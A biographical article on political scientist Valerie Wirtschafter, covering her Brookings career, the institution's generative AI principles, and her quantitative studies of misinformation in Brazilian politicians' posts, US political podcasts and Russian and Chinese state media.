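# Valerie Wirtschafter: career and research on information manipulation, elections and AI

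## From Bowdoin College to a Brookings fellowship

Valerie Wirtschafter is a political scientist and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, DC. She studies how false claims and state propaganda spread through new media, and how AI affects elections and democratic government. Much of her work concerns Latin America. She is known for quantitative studies of large amounts of online material. In *Audible reckoning*, a February 2023 Brookings study of popular political podcasts, she found that ten series accounted for more than 60% of the unsubstantiated or false claims in her data. She later studied Russian state media on TikTok and the corrections that users of X (formerly Twitter) attach to misleading posts.

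Researchers in this field use some of its basic terms differently. Broadly, misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Some writers reserve the word for honest error. Stover (2026), in *What Is Misinformation?*, limits it to false information that people share without malicious intent. The broad sense suits work like Wirtschafter's better, since a podcast transcript records what a host claimed but is poor evidence of whether the host believed it. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to shape opinion at home or abroad, usually by hiding or misrepresenting its source. It need not involve false statements, because true stories published under a false name can also shape opinion.

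### Brookings and its AI initiative

Brookings' *Experts* counts more than 250 people affiliated with the institution, many of them based elsewhere. They publish public policy research and recommendations, but Brookings itself takes no positions. Under its published independence rules, scholars choose their own methods and have the final word on their conclusions, and staff may not lobby or promote a donor's interests. Wirtschafter's findings and proposals are therefore her own and her co-authors'.

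Brookings divides its researchers among programs such as Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, and Foreign Policy. Wirtschafter works in Foreign Policy and in the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology (AIET) Initiative, which spans the programs. Brookings founded the initiative in 2018 to improve the governance of new technologies through research and by bringing together people from technology and policy. Elham Tabassi has directed it since March 2025 (Brookings, 2025). She was previously chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and was lead author of its guide to managing AI risks. The initiative does its own research and connects the work of other groups. Brookings lists seven of these groups, whose subjects include China, education and market regulation.

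### Latin America, global health and UCLA

Before turning to data analysis, Wirtschafter studied history and Latin American studies at Bowdoin College in Maine, earning a B.A. in 2012. This date and those that follow come from her June 2024 CV. For the next two years she was a senior associate at the consultancy Global Health Strategies. She worked there on Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation projects, including Grand Challenges in Global Health, which involved the US government's aid agency and a Canadian partner. According to her Brookings staff profile, her consulting focused on health and development in Brazil.

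She spent 2014–15 as a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, supporting projects on Latin America and on the role of women in foreign policy. In 2015–16, as the US government loosened restrictions on business with Cuba, she advised American companies that wanted to enter the Cuban market, including Starwood Hotels and Resorts, which opened the first US hotel in Havana since 1959.

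In 2017–18 Wirtschafter worked as a researcher for Evidence in Governance and Politics, a network of scholars who run field experiments. She supported a six-country study of community policing, in which officers build regular contact with residents. The study was a "Metaketa", the network's name for a group of coordinated trials that test the same kind of program in several places to see whether a result from one country holds in another.

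She earned an M.A. in political science in 2018 and a Ph.D. in 2021 from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to an older version of her Brookings profile, her dissertation dealt with new media and perceptions of violence in Brazil. During the doctorate she also took two short courses in quantitative methods: a workshop at Claremont Graduate University in June 2019 and UCLA's Summer Institute in Computational Social Science a year later. She lists R, Stata and Python among her tools and speaks Spanish and Portuguese, and most of her later studies of Latin American media needed both the quantitative and the language skills.

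Her time at UCLA overlapped with her first months at Brookings. She dates her work at Brookings from spring 2021, and her first listed commentary there, published on April 29, tracked social media reaction to the pause in use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. That summer she taught at UCLA again, as the instructor of an upper-division course she had designed on international politics in the digital age.

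### From senior data analyst to fellow

Wirtschafter was a senior data analyst in Brookings' AIET Initiative before she became a fellow, and her contributor page on Lawfare, a legal and national security site, still lists the earlier title. She held that post when she and Chris Meserole, then the initiative's research director, went on a Lawfare program to discuss their January 2022 study of election falsehoods in podcasts. Brookings also posted the discussion. Brookings later introduced her as a fellow in *Parsing disinformation in the Israel-Hamas conflict*, a podcast episode about the war that began in October 2023. She was therefore promoted after January 2022, probably before the end of 2023, and no later than June 2024, when her CV gave "fellow" as her current position.

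Between April and August 2021, before she received the new title, she published four commentaries as sole author, on subjects from the Black Lives Matter movement to protests in Cuba.

As chair of the Brookings Data Network, she also designed and led data science training for staff. She says she helped with data and methods on dozens of Brookings research products. Her role widened with the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a user's instructions.

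### Rules for generative AI at Brookings

After the release of ChatGPT, Brookings' interim president, Amy Liu, and its executives formed an Emerging Technologies Advisory Group of 17 staff members from every program, business unit and job level. Wirtschafter and her colleague Shannon Meraw co-chaired the group and described its work in a December 2023 Brookings article, *Putting research into practice*.

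The group first looked at the policies of other research organisations, universities and publishers. These ranged from a ban on all uses to permission with strong disclosure, and the group found little public guidance from other think tanks. It then surveyed the whole staff. People at all levels were already using the tools, mostly to save time when editing and summarising text or drafting event titles and marketing material. They also wanted guidance on what was acceptable. The group compared the most common and riskiest uses with Brookings' existing policies and wrote four principles to fill the gaps.

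The fullest statement of them is Brookings' *Provisional Principles for the Use of Generative AI* (2024), updated on January 5 of that year. It applies to employees and to outside affiliates such as nonresident fellows, in research and in operations alike, and extends to other kinds of AI such as facial recognition. Staff must do four things:

- **Follow existing policies**, including those on quality review, plagiarism and research misconduct.
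- **Check the output.** Users and their supervisors must review whatever an AI model produces, or have a qualified colleague review it, before it goes into a Brookings product. The user remains accountable for errors.
- **Protect sensitive data.** Nobody may enter personal or other sensitive information into a generative AI tool without first confirming that the tool will protect it and that the work is not high-risk.
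- **Disclose the use of AI**, always to a supervisor, reviewer or editor, and in some cases to the public.

The disclosure rule's public requirements are stricter for images than for text. Any published image made with a generative tool must be labeled. Communications staff must also confirm that the tool's training images were in the public domain or that the tool holds full copyright over them, which excludes any image generator whose maker will not reveal its training data. A researcher who uses a chatbot to brainstorm, refine an argument and tighten the prose must tell an editor but not readers. The author must disclose the chatbot publicly, by citing it, only when its output appears "verbatim at length".

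This arrangement relies mainly on honest internal reporting and leaves some important boundaries to judgement. The principles do not define "at length", and staff must ask their supervisors which data count as sensitive and which work counts as high-risk. Brookings presented the text as a first step that it would adapt as the tools and the law changed. A version of its policy page from the tenure of Liu's successor, Cecilia Rouse, still describes the principles as provisional and summarises the same four duties.

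Wirtschafter's Brookings profile describes the principles as "helping set the standard" for think tanks. The advisory group's own search found that few of Brookings's peers had published any guidance by late 2023, which supports the narrower claim that Brookings was early. Brookings gives no evidence of influence, such as another think tank that adopted the principles or borrowed from them.

### Affiliations and outside influence

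Brookings makes a larger claim in the same profile, that Wirtschafter's work has "reshaped policy at leading tech companies", but doesn't identify the companies or the policies. Salzburg Global, a nonprofit that convenes international meetings, makes a milder claim in its online biography *Valerie Wirtschafter* (2026), that her work "influenced" technology policy. It doesn't give an example either. The Brookings claim is best read as her employer's assessment.

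Her outside affiliations do show that she has had regular contact with the people who write such policies. The Brookings profile, whose list of press appearances ends in June 2024, names four:

| Body | Her role | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism | Member, Hash Sharing Working Group | Helps technology companies keep terrorist material off their services |
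| Christchurch Call Advisory Network | Member | Advises governments and companies that pledged to act against violent extremist content after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Term member | Promotes research and debate on foreign policy |
| American Political Science Association, Centennial Center | Member, advisory board | Supports research in political science |

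The forum's hash sharing is directly relevant to content moderation, which is a platform's rules and actions for removing, labelling or limiting what users post. A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image or video. When one company identifies a terrorist video, it can share the hash so that other companies can find copies on their own services without exchanging the video itself. The older version of the Brookings profile listed only the political science board, so the other three affiliations appear to be later additions.

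### A fellow in 2026, and a study of AI in government

Georgia Tech still listed Wirtschafter as a fellow in both Foreign Policy and the AIET Initiative when it announced a talk by her in spring 2026. Salzburg Global's February 2026 biography also credits her with leading Brookings' internal adoption of emerging technologies.

By then she had begun studying the US government's own use of AI. For *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which Brookings published on April 15, 2026, she analysed the inventories in which federal agencies report their uses of AI. She also drew on federal job listings, White House budget office memoranda, public submissions to the government, and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. The number of agencies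 reporting rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. Use remained concentrated in large agencies. Five of them accounted for more than half of the entries, and the average large agency reported 211 uses in 2025, compared with 48 for a midsize agency and five for a small one.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth is real. Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, the budget office clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, and many entries lack an identifier that would let researchers follow them from year to year. Wirtschafter acknowledges these problems and attributes the rise partly to better reporting and partly to wider use. The problems affect her finding about safeguards less, because it concerns whether the reports are complete. The government classes a use as high-impact when the AI's output is the principal basis for certain consequential decisions, and agencies must then describe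 their testing, monitoring and appeal procedures. Reports on more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of that information. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency failed to run a test or ran it without reporting it.

She also looked at whether the government had the staff to manage these systems. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs it had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The share reached about 8% in 2024, after the Biden administration ordered a hiring drive, then fell as the second Trump administration cut the workforce.

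In *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, a January 2026 commentary for Brookings, Wirtschafter put part of the blame on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led in its first months. About a quarter of the AI job listings dated from 2024 or later. Many people hired through those listings would still have been on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the mass dismissals began in February 2025. She also argued that DOGE gave the remaining employees a reason to resist AI by tying it to job cuts. The staffing argument is plausible but indirect, since not every listing leads to a hire, and she wrote in the April report that it was unclear how many of the new AI specialists had left.

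She recommends permanent career paths for technologists, more flexible budgets and fuller public reporting. In a TechRadar opinion piece based on the study, *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI, talent, transparency, and flexibility*, she suggested starting with uses that citizens would notice and welcome, such as help with taxes or better weather prediction. She also warned that visible failures could further reduce already low trust in government, citing the automated benefits scandals in the Netherlands and Australia.

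## Academic research on violence and false news, and commentary on Latin America

Wirtschafter's academic research began with violence and later turned to false news, and most of it concerns Brazil. Her UCLA dissertation, with the main title "The people formerly known as the audience", is about new media and violence in Brazil. According to its subtitle, it focuses on the political effects of crowdsourced news, in which ordinary people report what they see without waiting for journalists or the police. Her CV and staff profile do not describe the findings.

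Rio de Janeiro offers an example of such news, though Wirtschafter may not have studied it. Milhorance (2018), in *The apps that map violence*, reported that more and more Rio residents were subscribing to apps that map shootings and robberies as they happen. One man who worked on the streets for a rehabilitation clinic always checked his phone before going anywhere and avoided any place with a red spot, which meant gunfire. Such apps can keep people safer, but a constant feed of shootings may also change how dangerous they think their city is and what they want politicians to do about it.

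In *How Does Armed Conflict Shape Investment?*, Blair, Christensen and Wirtschafter (2022) examined violence and foreign investment in the mining industry, where a company cannot move its ore deposit away from the fighting. Later researchers cite the article for the finding that armed conflict does not necessarily harm investors, who withdraw only when violence directly affects their own sites. If that is right, the amount of fighting in a country is a poor guide to whether a particular mine will lose its funding, and a government that wants to keep investors has a reason to guard the mines first.

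### Detecting false stories without links

Wirtschafter's most detailed academic study of false news is about Brazilian politicians. *Detecting Misinformation: Identifying False News Spread by Political Leaders in the Global South* (Wirtschafter, Batista Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find false stories in social media posts that contain no link to a website. She wrote it with Frederico Batista Pereira, Natália Bueno, Nara Pavão, João Pedro Oliveira dos Santos and Felipe Nunes, and published it in the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* on January 31, 2024. Meta helped fund the research. Her CV still gives the paper a slightly different title, close to that of the preprint (Batista Pereira, Bueno and colleagues, 2022).

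Researchers in the United States and Europe have usually detected misinformation by compiling a list of unreliable websites and counting the posts that link to them. But an unreliable site may also publish true stories, so a link to it is weak evidence that a particular post is false. The method also misses the many false stories that have no link. In Brazil, false stories often circulate as plain text, or as text with a video or image, on WhatsApp and elsewhere. About 75% of the posts in the study had no link to an outside site.

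The team collected just over four million Facebook, Instagram and Twitter posts published from 2018 to 2020 by 945 political leaders. The leaders included the president, cabinet members, governors, members of Congress and 2020 mayoral candidates in the state capitals. For examples of false stories, the team used 4,050 texts from Boatos, a Brazilian fact-checking site that reproduces the exact wording of rumours. Many other Brazilian fact-checkers only summarise them.

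The method had five steps:

1. The team trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on the 4,050 false texts and an equal number of Facebook posts from 23 established news outlets. It used Naive Bayes, a simple technique that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence for one category or the other.
2. It ran this classifier on all the politicians' posts and set aside those with less than a 10% estimated probability of being false. From these it drew 2,000 posts for each platform. Two research assistants checked that none of them contained a known false story. The team now had examples of how politicians normally write.
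3. It trained a new classifier for each platform on the false texts and these ordinary posts, then discarded every post with less than a 90% estimated probability of being false. That left 423,191 "suspicious" posts, about a tenth of the total.
4. It compared each suspicious post with each Boatos story. To do so, it turned every text into a list of numbers, one for each word, and gave more weight to unusual words. It then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 0 when two texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. The team discarded pairs that scored below 0.4, which left about 4,100 posts.
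5. Two Portuguese-speaking coders read each remaining post beside the rumour that it resembled. A third coder reviewed every disagreement and every post that both had marked as false. The final count was 421 false posts.

One of the 421 combined a video with a false text about Fernando Haddad, the Workers' Party candidate who lost the 2018 presidential election to Jair Bolsonaro. The text claimed that Haddad had created programs called "gay kit" and "crack benefit". According to Wirtschafter and colleagues, most of the matches did not quote the Boatos texts directly. A search for exact wording would therefore have missed them.

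The classifiers for the three platforms were 92% to 96% accurate on test data, but that is less impressive given how rare false posts are. Only about one in a thousand of the suspicious posts matched a known false story. The classifiers also responded more to style than to truth. The team found that most of the reputable articles the first classifier mislabelled as false used sensational language or clickbait, while most of the rumours it mislabelled as real read like ordinary news. The method therefore depends on human readers to separate false claims from posts that merely resemble them or even refute them. This makes it slow, and the team acknowledges that it may be less useful for monitoring large amounts of material in real time.

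### Disagreement between detection methods

The team compared its results with two methods based on links. Both used a Facebook dataset of web addresses that fact-checkers had flagged as false. One counted posts that linked to any of the 228 websites on which those addresses appeared, and the other counted only links to the 365 exact addresses.

| Method | Posts flagged | Share of all posts | Politicians flagged |
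|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 421 | 0.01% | 146 (15%) |
| Website | 38,695 | 0.96% | 478 (51%) |
| Exact address | 50 | 0.001% | 14 or 18 (under 2%) |

The article gives both figures for politicians in the last row. All three methods put the share of posts with misinformation below 1%, but their counts of the politicians responsible differ widely. They also flag different posts, with only 19 appearing in both the text and website results.

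Most of what the website method found was probably not false. The team randomly sampled 200 posts that the method had flagged, and 139 of them had working links. Fact-checkers had examined the linked stories in only eight of those cases and judged seven to be false or misleading. Of the posts or linked stories the research assistants could assess, they rated about 70% as partisan. The website method seems mainly to measure how often politicians share slanted news rather than false stories.

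The website results differed from the text results partly because of the website list. The team knew of no public, systematic catalogue of unreliable Brazilian sites, so in the main analysis one flagged story was usually enough to put a site on the list. But the two sets of results still had little in common when the team used only the 59 sites with at least two flagged stories.

The choice of method also affects conclusions about who shares false news. In the text results, politicians from parties in Bolsonaro's 2018 electoral coalition were more likely to have shared a false story, and this held across several statistical models. Politicians who posted more were also more likely to have shared one. Age and education made little clear difference, although some earlier studies found that they predict such behaviour among ordinary users. The results are limited evidence of a partisan gap,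 because members of Haddad's coalition were also more likely than politicians outside both coalitions to have shared at least one false story. In the model of how many false stories each politician shared, the difference between the two coalitions was not statistically significant.

The median post that the text method identified as containing misinformation received ten times as many reactions as the median post without it. The identified posts may also have been angrier or dealt with more popular subjects, so this does not prove that falsehood caused the reactions.

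### How many false posts the method misses

To measure errors, the team asked Boatos to review 1,509 of the politicians' posts. The team tested each method on its own sample, in which about half of the posts had been flagged. The text method was far better at avoiding false alarms. Boatos considered about one in six of that method's flagged posts true or impossible to verify, compared with about six in seven for the website method. These posts made up 8.3% of the text method's whole sample and 44% of the website method's.

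The text method does much worse at finding all the false posts. Boatos also reviewed a random sample of 501 posts and rated four (0.8%) as false and another 2.4% as rumours, exaggerations or otherwise misleading. The text method had flagged none of these. If 0.8% of all the politicians' posts were false, the total would be about 32,000, compared with the 421 the method found. Four posts are a small basis for this estimate, but even a quarter of that rate would mean about 8,000 false posts.

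The method probably misses most false posts, so the figure of 0.01% is best read as a minimum. The article describes these false negatives as "only a small number", which is true as a share of all posts. The broader conclusion that politicians rarely share falsehoods is better supported, although the rate in the random sample would be about 3% if exaggerations and rumours were counted.

The gap exists mainly because the method can only find stories that Boatos has already debunked. The team checked 200 stories from five other Brazilian fact-checkers and found 66 false ones that Boatos had not covered. Boatos and the others never disagreed about a story they had both examined, so the problem is coverage more than accuracy. If Boatos debunked more of the rumours that helped Bolsonaro than of those that helped Haddad, the partisan comparison would also make Bolsonaro's allies look worse than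 they were. The method is therefore more useful for finding posts that repeat known falsehoods than for estimating how much falsehood politicians spread.

The human coders also missed some matches. A third coder reviewed 335 posts that the first two had rejected and classed six as matches to a false story. At that rate, the first two would have missed roughly 60 more among all the posts they rejected.

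### Further research on Brazilian voters

The detection study shows what politicians posted but not whether anyone believed it. It describes detection as a first step towards learning whether politicians' support for false stories makes people more likely to believe them or worsens political divisions.

In her June 2024 CV, Wirtschafter listed three further projects on Brazil as working papers or ongoing research:

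- "Political elites and the appeal of fake news in Brazil", which takes up the role of political leaders.
- "Sincere or opportunistic? Understanding the nature of election fraud beliefs in Brazil". The title points to a common difficulty in research on public opinion. People who say that an election was stolen may believe it, or may say it to support their side.
- "Harmonizing Political Discussions: Strategies to Mitigate Incivility in Brazilian WhatsApp Groups", which concerns ways to reduce hostility in group chats.

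She was working on the first two with Batista Pereira, Bueno, Nunes and Pavão. Simon Chauchard and Fernando Mello joined the same group for the WhatsApp project, which was probably the newest, since it is not listed in a September 2023 CV from the Brookings Institution (2023). The CVs include no results for any of the three.

The distinction between sincere and opportunistic claims matters for policy because a correction may help someone who has made an honest mistake but is unlikely to change the behaviour of someone who already doubts the claim and repeats it out of loyalty.

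### Commentary on democracy in Latin America

Wirtschafter also writes short commentaries for Brookings on Latin American politics. Many are about "democratic resilience and democratic erosion", as Brookings put it in an older profile of her. Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, often by elected leaders.

Her commentaries on Brazil covered the 2022 presidential election and its aftermath. On October 7, between the two rounds of voting, she published "Will Brazil's elections be a victory for democracy?" After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated Bolsonaro, the title of her November 9 commentary called the outcome "a victory for democracy". On January 8, 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Four days later, she and Ted Piccone published "Anti-democratic sentiment boils over in Brazil".

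She was similarly critical of Mexico. In March 2023, a few weeks after Mexico's Congress approved deep cuts to the country's electoral authority, she and Arturo Sarukhan, a former Mexican ambassador to the United States, published "Mexico takes another step toward its authoritarian past". That November, three days after Javier Milei won Argentina's presidential election, she published "Argentina dives into the unknown with lessons for future elections". In January 2024 she published a commentary on the international spread of Brazilian organised crime.

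### Links to her Brookings research

The detection study's central problem also arises in podcasts, which Wirtschafter was studying at Brookings over the same period. Spoken claims have no links, so a list of unreliable websites is of little use for finding false ones, and researchers have to search the words themselves. Wirtschafter and colleagues cite her January 2022 podcast study with Chris Meserole as an example of keyword searching, and suggest that text-based methods could help fill the gap in research on podcasts and YouTube.

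Wirtschafter's academic research and her research at Brookings developed together. She published a Brookings commentary on the difficulty of detecting misinformation in podcasts in August 2021, before she and her co-authors released the 2022 preprint on Brazil. Both lines of research rely on fact-checkers to establish what is false and on software to narrow down a collection of text too large for people to read.

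## Measuring false claims and state propaganda in podcasts, search results and social media

In her best-known research at Brookings, Wirtschafter counts false claims and state propaganda in media that other researchers had largely neglected. She began with podcasts in 2021 and later studied search engines and social networks, often with colleagues.

### Why podcasts were hard to study

Wirtschafter wrote in Brookings' *The challenge of detecting misinformation in podcasting* in August 2021 that few researchers had looked for false claims in podcasts, although about 41% of Americans listened to them every month. Transcribing hours of audio was expensive, and short claims were hard to find in long transcripts. In her later data, the average transcript ran to 9,734 words and the average fact-checked claim to 17. She also thought that researchers had underestimated the medium because episodes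 rarely go viral and many people associated podcasts with prestige series such as *Serial*.

Companies did little to moderate podcasts, partly because of how episodes reach listeners. A podcaster publishes each episode through an RSS feed, a public file that lists a show's episodes and links to the audio. Apps such as Apple Podcasts read the feed and play the audio, which usually sits on another company's servers. If Apple drops a show, listeners can still play its feed in another app. In *Policy recommendations for addressing content moderation in podcasts* (Brookings, April 2022), Wirtschafter and Chris Meserole therefore argued that an app's main decision is what to play and amplify. Listeners could not reply to an episode as they could to a tweet. In 2021 Apple's reporting tool had no category for false content, and Spotify offered no obvious way to report an episode.

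The open feeds did help researchers, because anyone could download the audio. Wirtschafter's first test compared more than 8,000 episodes of popular political podcasts with false claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had examined. More than a tenth of the episodes contained potentially false information, though the article reporting the test describes only automated matching.

### From recording to result

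Her later work added human review. Wirtschafter (2023) illustrates why in *Appendices for Audible Reckoning*, using a claim President Joe Biden made in an April 2021 speech on guns. He said that a person could buy whatever they wanted at a gun show without a background check, which PolitiFact found to be an exaggeration. The claim came up in an episode of *The Sean Hannity Show*.

Wirtschafter transcribed podcast audio with Microsoft's Azure speech-to-text service and also used YouTube captions for some episodes. A program then moved a window about 30% longer than the claim across each transcript, a few words at a time. The extra length allowed for small changes in wording. At each position the program calculated the cosine similarity between the window and the claim, the same measure of shared words that she and her co-authors used on Brazilian politicians' posts. It kept the best match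 in the episode if the score was at least 0.5. She found that the quality of matches fell quickly below that level.

The gun-show passage scored 0.781. It repeated Biden's words almost exactly, but it ended with "no thats completely a lie". The score depends on shared words, so a short denial lowers it only slightly. A human reviewer saw that the host was refuting the claim, so Wirtschafter did not count the passage.

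At least two coders independently reviewed every match, and a third settled disagreements, which arose in 3% of cases. They counted an episode if the host endorsed a false claim, repeated it approvingly without refuting it, or let a guest make it unchallenged. In one clear case, a guest on *The Charlie Kirk Show* falsely said that Bank of America was giving a billion dollars to Black Lives Matter. In a more debatable case, Hannity played a speech in which President Donald Trump falsely said that Democrats had asked for a steel border barrier. He then called the speech "a strong case". The coders counted this too, although Hannity had praised the speech as a whole and had not repeated the claim about steel.

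### Podcasts and the stolen-election claim

For a study that Brookings published in January 2022, on the eve of the first anniversary of the attack on the US Capitol, Wirtschafter and Meserole identified 23 political podcasts in Apple's top 100 for November 2020 and obtained episodes of 20 of them. The episodes dated from August 20, 2020, when Biden accepted the Democratic nomination, to the day of the attack, January 6, 2021. The researchers searched for terms such as "stolen election", "missing usb cards" and "sharpies", a reference to the rumour that marker pens had cost Trump votes in Arizona. They also searched for "stop the steel", probably to catch transcription errors. Two coders then checked whether anyone on the show had endorsed a false or misleading story about the election.

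They found such endorsements in 393 of 1,490 episodes (26%). The share rose from 6% before election day (49 of 824) to 52% from election day on (344 of 666). The claims did not fade after December 8, the deadline by which states were supposed to resolve election disputes. In the week before the attack, about 60% of episodes endorsed them.

A few prolific shows produced much of this total. *Bannon's War Room*, hosted by Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, accounted for 127 of the 393 episodes. Hannity's show and Rush Limbaugh's each endorsed false claims in about half of their episodes, while six of the 20 shows never did. The 52% is therefore a share of all the episodes that popular shows released, and is a poor guide to a typical show.

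Some hosts cast doubt on the election result before the vote. Glenn Beck told his audience weeks beforehand that nobody would believe the result because the voting rules had changed, according to *Election Falsehoods Surged on Podcasts Before Capitol Riots, Researchers Find* (Thompson, 2022), a New York Times report on the study.

Wirtschafter and Meserole could not obtain *The Rachel Maddow Show*, *The Lincoln Project* or *Tim Pool Daily* for their sample. Most episodes of Rudy Giuliani's podcast had disappeared from the internet, leaving only two from after the election. Giuliani was one of Trump's lawyers and made false election claims elsewhere, so they considered the count for his podcast a significant underestimate.

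### *Audible reckoning*

In *Audible reckoning*, her 2023 study for Brookings, Wirtschafter extended the research to 79 series and 36,603 episodes. She took political talk shows from two of Apple's top-100 lists, from November 2020 and April 2021, and added similar shows that Apple recommended to their listeners. She collected every available episode up to late January 2022. She compared the transcripts with 11,087 claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false and 5,974 from Snopes, another fact-checking site. She also used separate keyword lists for the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic.

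| Episodes | Number | Share with a false or unsubstantiated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 36,603 | 1 in 20 |
| August 20, 2020 to January 6, 2021 (election claims) | 3,916 | 1 in 7 |
| Episodes about the pandemic, from January 2020 (COVID-19 claims) | more than 5,000 | 1 in 8 |

Of the 79 series, 56 (71%) made at least one such claim and 12 made more than 50. *Bannon's War Room* made the most claims and had the highest percentage of episodes containing one, at nearly 20%. In seven other series, the percentage exceeded 10%. The ten series that made most of the claims all had conservative-leaning hosts.

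False election claims appeared in 3% of episodes before election day and in more than 28% from then until January 6. Among shows in Apple's top 100 at the time, the later figure was higher, at over 50%, much as in the 2022 study.

Pandemic claims were less partisan. Most promoted unproven treatments or preventives. These claims appeared in more than three times as many episodes as claims about vaccines, the next most common category. The largest surge followed a July 2020 press conference where America's Frontline Doctors promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Within two weeks, at least 42 episodes had repeated claims that it worked. No host in the dataset endorsed the story that vaccines contained microchips. Hosts more often misunderstood real research or relied on preprints, papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed. *War Room* was again an exception, accounting for nearly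 three-quarters of the conspiracy claims about COVID-19.

The coders used a strict standard for these claims. They counted praise of hydroxychloroquine only after the US drug regulator withdrew its emergency authorisation in June 2020, and they never counted the theory that the virus accidentally escaped from a laboratory. They treated "I think masks are child abuse" as an opinion and "masks will kill you" as a false claim. They did not count a story about one friend's fertility problems after vaccination, but they did count a general statement that vaccines cause miscarriages.

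Podcasters also corrected false claims. Ben Shapiro, a conservative, refuted them in nearly 50 episodes, more than any other host, and about 20 of those refutations concerned fellow conservatives.

Wirtschafter recommended that podcast apps publish clearer rules on what they will carry and recommend, and let listeners report or comment on individual episodes. She suggested Twitter's Community Notes as one model. She also wanted larger podcasts to disclose their funders, but opposed government pressure to remove legal speech. Brookings disclosed that Apple, whose app was a main target of these proposals, was one of its donors when she began the research.

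### Bias, selection and missed claims

Fact-checkers may examine conservatives more often than liberals, which could skew the comparison. Wirtschafter tested for this using the fact-checked claims that came up in the podcasts, whether hosts shared or refuted them. Conservative figures had made 928 of these claims and liberal figures 254, or roughly four to one. But hosts had shared conservative figures' false claims 681 times and liberal figures' only 16 times. Multiplying the 16 by four to correct for the imbalance still leaves a gap of about 11 to one.

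The study lists this result as conservative podcasters being 11 times more likely than liberal ones to share false claims. But the calculation compares whose claims hosts repeated, although conservative hosts did most of the repeating. It also doesn't adjust for how much each side produced. According to the show list in the appendices, conservative hosts made about 25,400 of the episodes and liberal hosts about 6,900. Adjusting for this as well would reduce the gap to about three to one, but that may overcorrect, because the four-to-one ratio already partly reflects what conservative shows chose to discuss. Neither adjustment can show whether fact-checkers judged the two sides by the same standard.

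The choice of topics also affects the comparison, because one of the two keyword lists covered claims that Democrats had stolen an election, which liberal hosts had little reason to make. A list about a false belief popular among liberals might have narrowed the gap in the overall totals.

Wirtschafter cited her sampling rule in response to the objection that she had picked the worst shows. The sample contained more conservative podcasts because they were popular and because Apple recommended them. The rule left out *The Joe Rogan Experience*, perhaps the most popular podcast in the world, because Spotify had exclusive rights to it and it had no public feed. The labels for the hosts' politics are rough. She based most of them on the accounts each host followed on Twitter, and *The Lincoln Project*, a podcast by anti-Trump campaigners, ended up among the conservative shows.

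Matching errors mostly make the counts too low. Azure's reported accuracy was only 75% to 80%, with most mistakes in names and places, and a keyword search can miss a claim if a name in it is misspelled. As in the Brazilian study, the software missed any false claim that the fact-checkers had not covered, unless a keyword search found it. Wirtschafter therefore called her results the "lowest possible floor". This is convincing for the pandemic counts but less so for the election counts, because the coders used a looser standard for the election. They counted any commentary on fraud stories that seemed designed to cast doubt on the election, including a host reading out someone else's claim without questioning it, so a stricter coder might have counted fewer episodes.

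### Chinese and Russian state media

Propaganda from state media, outlets that a government funds or controls, is easier to count in one respect, because researchers can identify it by its publisher without judging whether each item is false. Wirtschafter's studies of it relied largely on Hamilton 2.0, a tool from the Alliance for Securing Democracy that tracks government officials and state media from Russia, China and Iran.

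*Winning the Web* (2022), which Wirtschafter wrote with Jessica Brandt, Bret Schafer, Elen Aghekyan and Adya Danaditya, examined Chinese state media in search results. Every day for 120 days, the team recorded the first page of results for 12 terms on Google, Bing and YouTube. Beijing itself promoted some of these terms, so frequent state media results for those were unsurprising. The most telling result was for a neutral term, "Xinjiang", the name of the region where China has interned large numbers of Uyghurs. At least one Chinese state outlet appeared in the top ten news search results for it on 106 of the 120 days. Chinese state content may have appeared even more often, because outlets with no official link to Beijing also republish state media articles word for word.

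The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led her to focus on Russia. That March, she, Brandt and Danaditya published an article on podcasters who spread Russian disinformation about biological laboratories in Ukraine. In September 2023, she wrote about Kremlin narratives on US podcasts again in *Echoes across the airwaves*.

In *Working the Western Hemisphere*, Brandt and Wirtschafter (2022) also studied what Russian state media and diplomats posted on Twitter and Facebook for audiences in Latin America. They found that the share of these accounts' posts that were about Ukraine tripled as the conflict unfolded. Engagement rose significantly on Twitter but fell on Facebook.

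### Russian state media on TikTok

By 2024 Russian outlets were also using TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. US politicians were worried mainly about Chinese influence there. For *Tracing the rise of Russian state media on TikTok* (Brookings, May 2024), Wirtschafter tracked 70 Russian state-affiliated accounts from January 2022 to March 24, 2024. She looked for TikTok versions of accounts on the Hamilton list, then added other accounts they followed that TikTok had labelled as Russian state media.

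Fewer accounts posted than in 2022, but they posted more often. An active account averaged two or three posts a day in 2023 and four or five in early 2024. Engagement, which she defined as the sum of views, likes, shares and comments, rose from about three million a day in 2022 to six million in 2023 and 13 million in 2024. Engagement per post had not risen overall, so the growth came mainly from more posts.

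The average TikTok post received about 100,000 engagements, 3.5 times as many as a post on the messaging app Telegram and 20 times as many as one on X. Most engagements are views, which each platform counts differently. Excluding views, the average TikTok post still received 13 times as many engagements as one on X. Of the 50 most popular posts of 2024, 44 were on TikTok.

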